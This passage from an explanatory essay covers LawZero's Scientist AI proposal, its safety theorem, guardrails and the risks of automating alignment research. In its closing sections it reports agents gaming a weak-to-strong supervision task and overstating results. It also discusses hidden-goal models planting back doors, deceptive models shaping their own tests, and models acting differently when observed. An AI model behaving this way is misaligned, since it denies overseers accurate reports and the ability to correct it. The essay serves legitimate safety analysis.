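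The training data need preparation too. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, point out that it is true that Ptolemy wrote "the Sun revolves around the Earth", even though the claim itself is false. Before training, LawZero would therefore rewrite most text as a record of who said what, and reserve plain factual statements for things like measurements and proofs. The system would treat the truth of each recorded claim as an unknown to infer. If someone flooded the internet with pages saying the Earth is flat, the system should learn about the people who wrote them, not about the Earth. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said this would let people ask what the AI believes, not just what a person would say, and that the AI might withhold knowledge but would not lie.

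### Why its designers expect it to be safe

A predictor can go wrong by changing the world to fit its forecasts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. To prevent this, LawZero would train the system on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after it answers, a requirement the paper calls consequence-invariance. The system would also keep no memory between questions, and people could ask it to predict what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer.

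The theories themselves should also be unlikely to contain hidden agendas. A theory that needed ten extra bits to encode a hidden agenda would have 1/1,024 of the weight of the same theory without one, and a plan for deceiving people would surely need many more bits.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn part of this reasoning into a theorem. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with a safety filter, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount. The theorem says that

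P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If we sort randomly initialised predictors into groups with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and a dangerous predictor would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

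That number is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But errors often have a common cause. If one predictor in 1,000 had a general blind spot for slow manipulation that was enough to make it dangerous, R would be at least 1 in 1,000 however many messages there were. Bengio and colleagues reply that widespread errors tend to raise a predictor's training error and so move it to a different group. Changing groups doesn't remove the problem, because R is the worst case over all the groups.

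They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards dangerous behaviour. They concede that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove it. The theorem is useful because it identifies what must be true for the design to be safe, but it is not evidence that those conditions hold.

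### Checking what other AI does

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail that checks another system's actions before they take effect. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, the guardrail lists the plausible meanings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that a proposed action would break the rule under at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. This would stop an agent from exploiting a loophole by choosing the most convenient reading of a rule such as "do not harm patients".

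The same check would apply to the system's own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm. It compares that 30% with the chance of harm if the system doesn't answer. If that chance were 1%, answering would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, a 42-fold increase, so the system would withhold the answer.

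Small risks are harder to control. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the odds of harm by no more than 1%. If the effects compound, 500 such answers could raise the odds about 145-fold. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and say a real system would need to limit total risk as well as the risk from each answer. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would not be true if a doctor had an urgent question about an overdose.

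### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero has money and a detailed theory, but it has not shown a working Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropists (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*), and the governments of Canada and Germany have since provided CAN$300 million (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The July 2026 paper containing the safety theorem sets requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data, but gives no finished method for doing so.

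The only experimental paper on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 tested existing language models, not a Scientist AI. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read a particular sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. Models from three families could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether models might use such signals to recognise that they are in training.

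Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail. The 2025 proposal was to adapt the first guardrails from existing language models and train a system from scratch later. An adapted model would have learned by imitating people, so it would lack much of the protection described in the theory. Nobody has yet measured whether a full Scientist AI would be honest, or how its abilities would compare with those of ordinary models.

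### Could someone turn the predictor into an agent?

A short program could turn an AI that only answers questions into an agent. The program would ask what a person with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, add the result to the next question and repeat. Bengio and colleagues describe this method themselves and say that technical measures alone cannot prevent it. They want a second copy of the system to screen questions and answers, along with security measures and laws. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and stop the public from asking how agents would behave.

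These measures are reasonable for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but they would do little against someone who stole the model and ran it without the filters.

A commenter on a LessWrong post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objects that a program that rates chess moves is a classifier if we call its outputs "ratings" and an agent if we call them "moves", though nothing inside it has changed. A harmless description does prove little, but the designers rely on how the system learns, not on what they call it. If a program learned to rate moves from a fixed set of old games, it was never rewarded for winning, so its training gave it no incentive to distort its ratings. Once somebody always plays the top-rated move, however, the program and the player together form a system that plays to win. This kind of training can therefore make a predictor's answers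 more trustworthy without making the combined system safe.

LawZero now wants to build such combinations itself. Introducing a 2026 interview with Bengio on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin reports that Bengio has extended the design and believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the July theorem does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor, so the theorem does not establish Bengio's view.

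### Is choosing an experiment a kind of action?

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the best way to do science is usually to seek out information, as an agent does. A system that only studied old data would learn slowly, and one that chose new experiments would be acting on the world.

The 2025 proposal does include choosing experiments. A separate network would suggest experiments likely to reveal the most about which theory is right, the guardrail would reject dangerous or unethical ones, and people would carry out or simulate the rest. Bengio and colleagues think this could replace agents trained by trial and error. They also recognize that a system seeking information might tamper with its source, so they would exclude such tampering from the experiments it can consider.

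Fornasiere and colleagues separate the predictor further from the experiments. They write that if two theories fit the data equally well, Scientist AI would average over both and have no goal of finding out which is right. That goal must then come from a person or from a program built around the predictor.

This answers the objection for the predictor, but a person or a program must still search for information. If people do it, research will be slower than in an automated laboratory. If a program does it, the system's safety depends on a part that the theorem does not cover. The arrangement still has an advantage, because inspecting a short program that ranks experiments is far easier than finding a hidden goal in a neural network.

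### Can a true answer be dangerous?

An honest predictor could tell someone how to make a weapon, as any source of dual-use knowledge could. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* describes a less obvious risk. Someone asks how to cure cancer, and the predictor gives a series of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. Even if the answer is correct, the agent could be disastrous.

LawZero's reply is the guardrail, which would estimate the harm from releasing the plan. This should work if the designers have listed the right harms and the data contain enough evidence to foresee them. Bengio and colleagues say that choosing the harms is a very difficult question of values, and that their theorems do not show whether the data are sufficient. A predictor that underestimated a new danger could meet their definition of honesty and still approve the plan. Honesty therefore solves less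 of the problem than it appears to, although a dishonest guardrail would be worse in all of these cases.

### Would ordinary agents outcompete it?

Companies want AI that can do work as well as predict its results. According to Wiblin, Bengio argues that Scientist AI need not cost more, could be built in stages, and might be both more capable and more honest. Critics reply that it may arrive too late to matter, because leading models are improving so fast and are so expensive to match.

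Being late would also make it a weaker guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, because a more capable system could get around it. LawZero would have to keep pace with the companies whose agents it wants to monitor, or persuade them to adopt its methods. A weaker guardrail could still catch obvious dangers, such as an agent trying to copy itself to an outside server. Bengio and colleagues also hope that countries would agree more easily to limit the riskiest systems if they had a safe way to get many of AI's benefits.

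### When AI does research on alignment

Besides general science and guardrails, Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to help people find out whether superintelligent agents can be made safe at all. They think giving this job to an agent nobody can trust would be dangerous, because it might propose code with a back door that people could not detect, and the next system would then serve the agent's goals. In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio calls it absurd to race to have today's untrustworthy models design their successors, as the leading companies are trying to do.

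The case for automating alignment research is that human researchers may not finish it in time. AI is advancing quickly, partly because AI already helps to develop it, and safety work done only by people could fall behind. Much of the work is also ordinary engineering that models do well, such as writing code, running experiments and preparing data.

Checking the results is the hard part. A chemist can test whether a new compound forms, but researchers do not agree on how to measure whether a very capable AI is aligned. Engineers distinguish between verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, and validation, which is checking that the specification was the right one. An AI can help verify that a model passes a test for deception, but validation requires deciding whether passing the test means that the model is honest, which no score can establish.

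The AI doing the research may also share the flaw it is looking for. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new type of model is deceptive, and an independent researcher designs a test that honest models always pass and deceptive ones pass 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.1%

Now suppose a copy of the model designs the test, and a deceptive copy would make sure the model passed. The model then passes either way, so the chance stays at 10%. The published result could look the same in both cases. This could also happen without any scheming, if the copy has the same blind spot as the model.

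### Which alignment tasks could people delegate?

The safest tasks to delegate to an AI agent are those whose results people can check without trusting the agent. If an agent claims to have found a prompt that makes a model give dangerous advice, anyone can try the prompt. People can also check a formal proof by computer, or ask an agent to find a flaw that they planted. A report that no dangerous prompt exists is much harder to check, because the agent may not have searched well or may have hidden what it found.

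Anthropic tried the last of these in 2025, giving an agent a model that its researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The agent identified the goal in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. Because the researchers knew the answer, these figures are easy to trust, but they are a weaker guide to how well such an agent would find a flaw that arose by accident, which might be less distinct than a planted one.

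In April 2026, Anthropic reported a test on a problem closer to real alignment research, which is how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The experiment used a small model as the supervisor and measured how much of the gap between the two models the training recovered:

share recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

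For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong one could reach 80% with correct training data, a result of 70% recovers half the gap. Two human researchers spent a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude then worked on it for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

That is an impressive result on a task with a clear score, but the agents also looked for ways around the task. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. The agents' best method worked well on new maths problems and less well on code. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its full-sized models.

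The researchers could score the experiment only because they already had the correct answers. People supervising a superhuman AI would not have them, which is why researchers study the problem. A method that works when the answers are known may fail when they are not, and the agents have a strong incentive to find methods that suit the test.

Agents have done worse on open-ended research questions, and the agents in Epoch AI's test also overstated their results. In alignment research, an overstated result could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

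Given these results, a laboratory could use a model from a different developer as the researcher. This makes a shared flaw less likely, though models trained on similar data may still share some blind spots. The laboratory could also plant known errors among the real tasks and measure how many the agent reports. LawZero's experiment on disturbed activity is a reason for caution here, because a model that notices researchers interfering with it may behave differently while they are watching.

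A working Scientist AI would remove one source of doubt, since it would have no reason to protect a successor. It could estimate the chance that a piece of code contains a back door, and people could test those estimates on code in which they had hidden back doors. But they could not check a forecast that a particular superintelligent design will stay under human control in the same way, because there is no record of such systems. A well-calibrated predictor should therefore report great uncertainty, and people would have to decide how much risk to accept.
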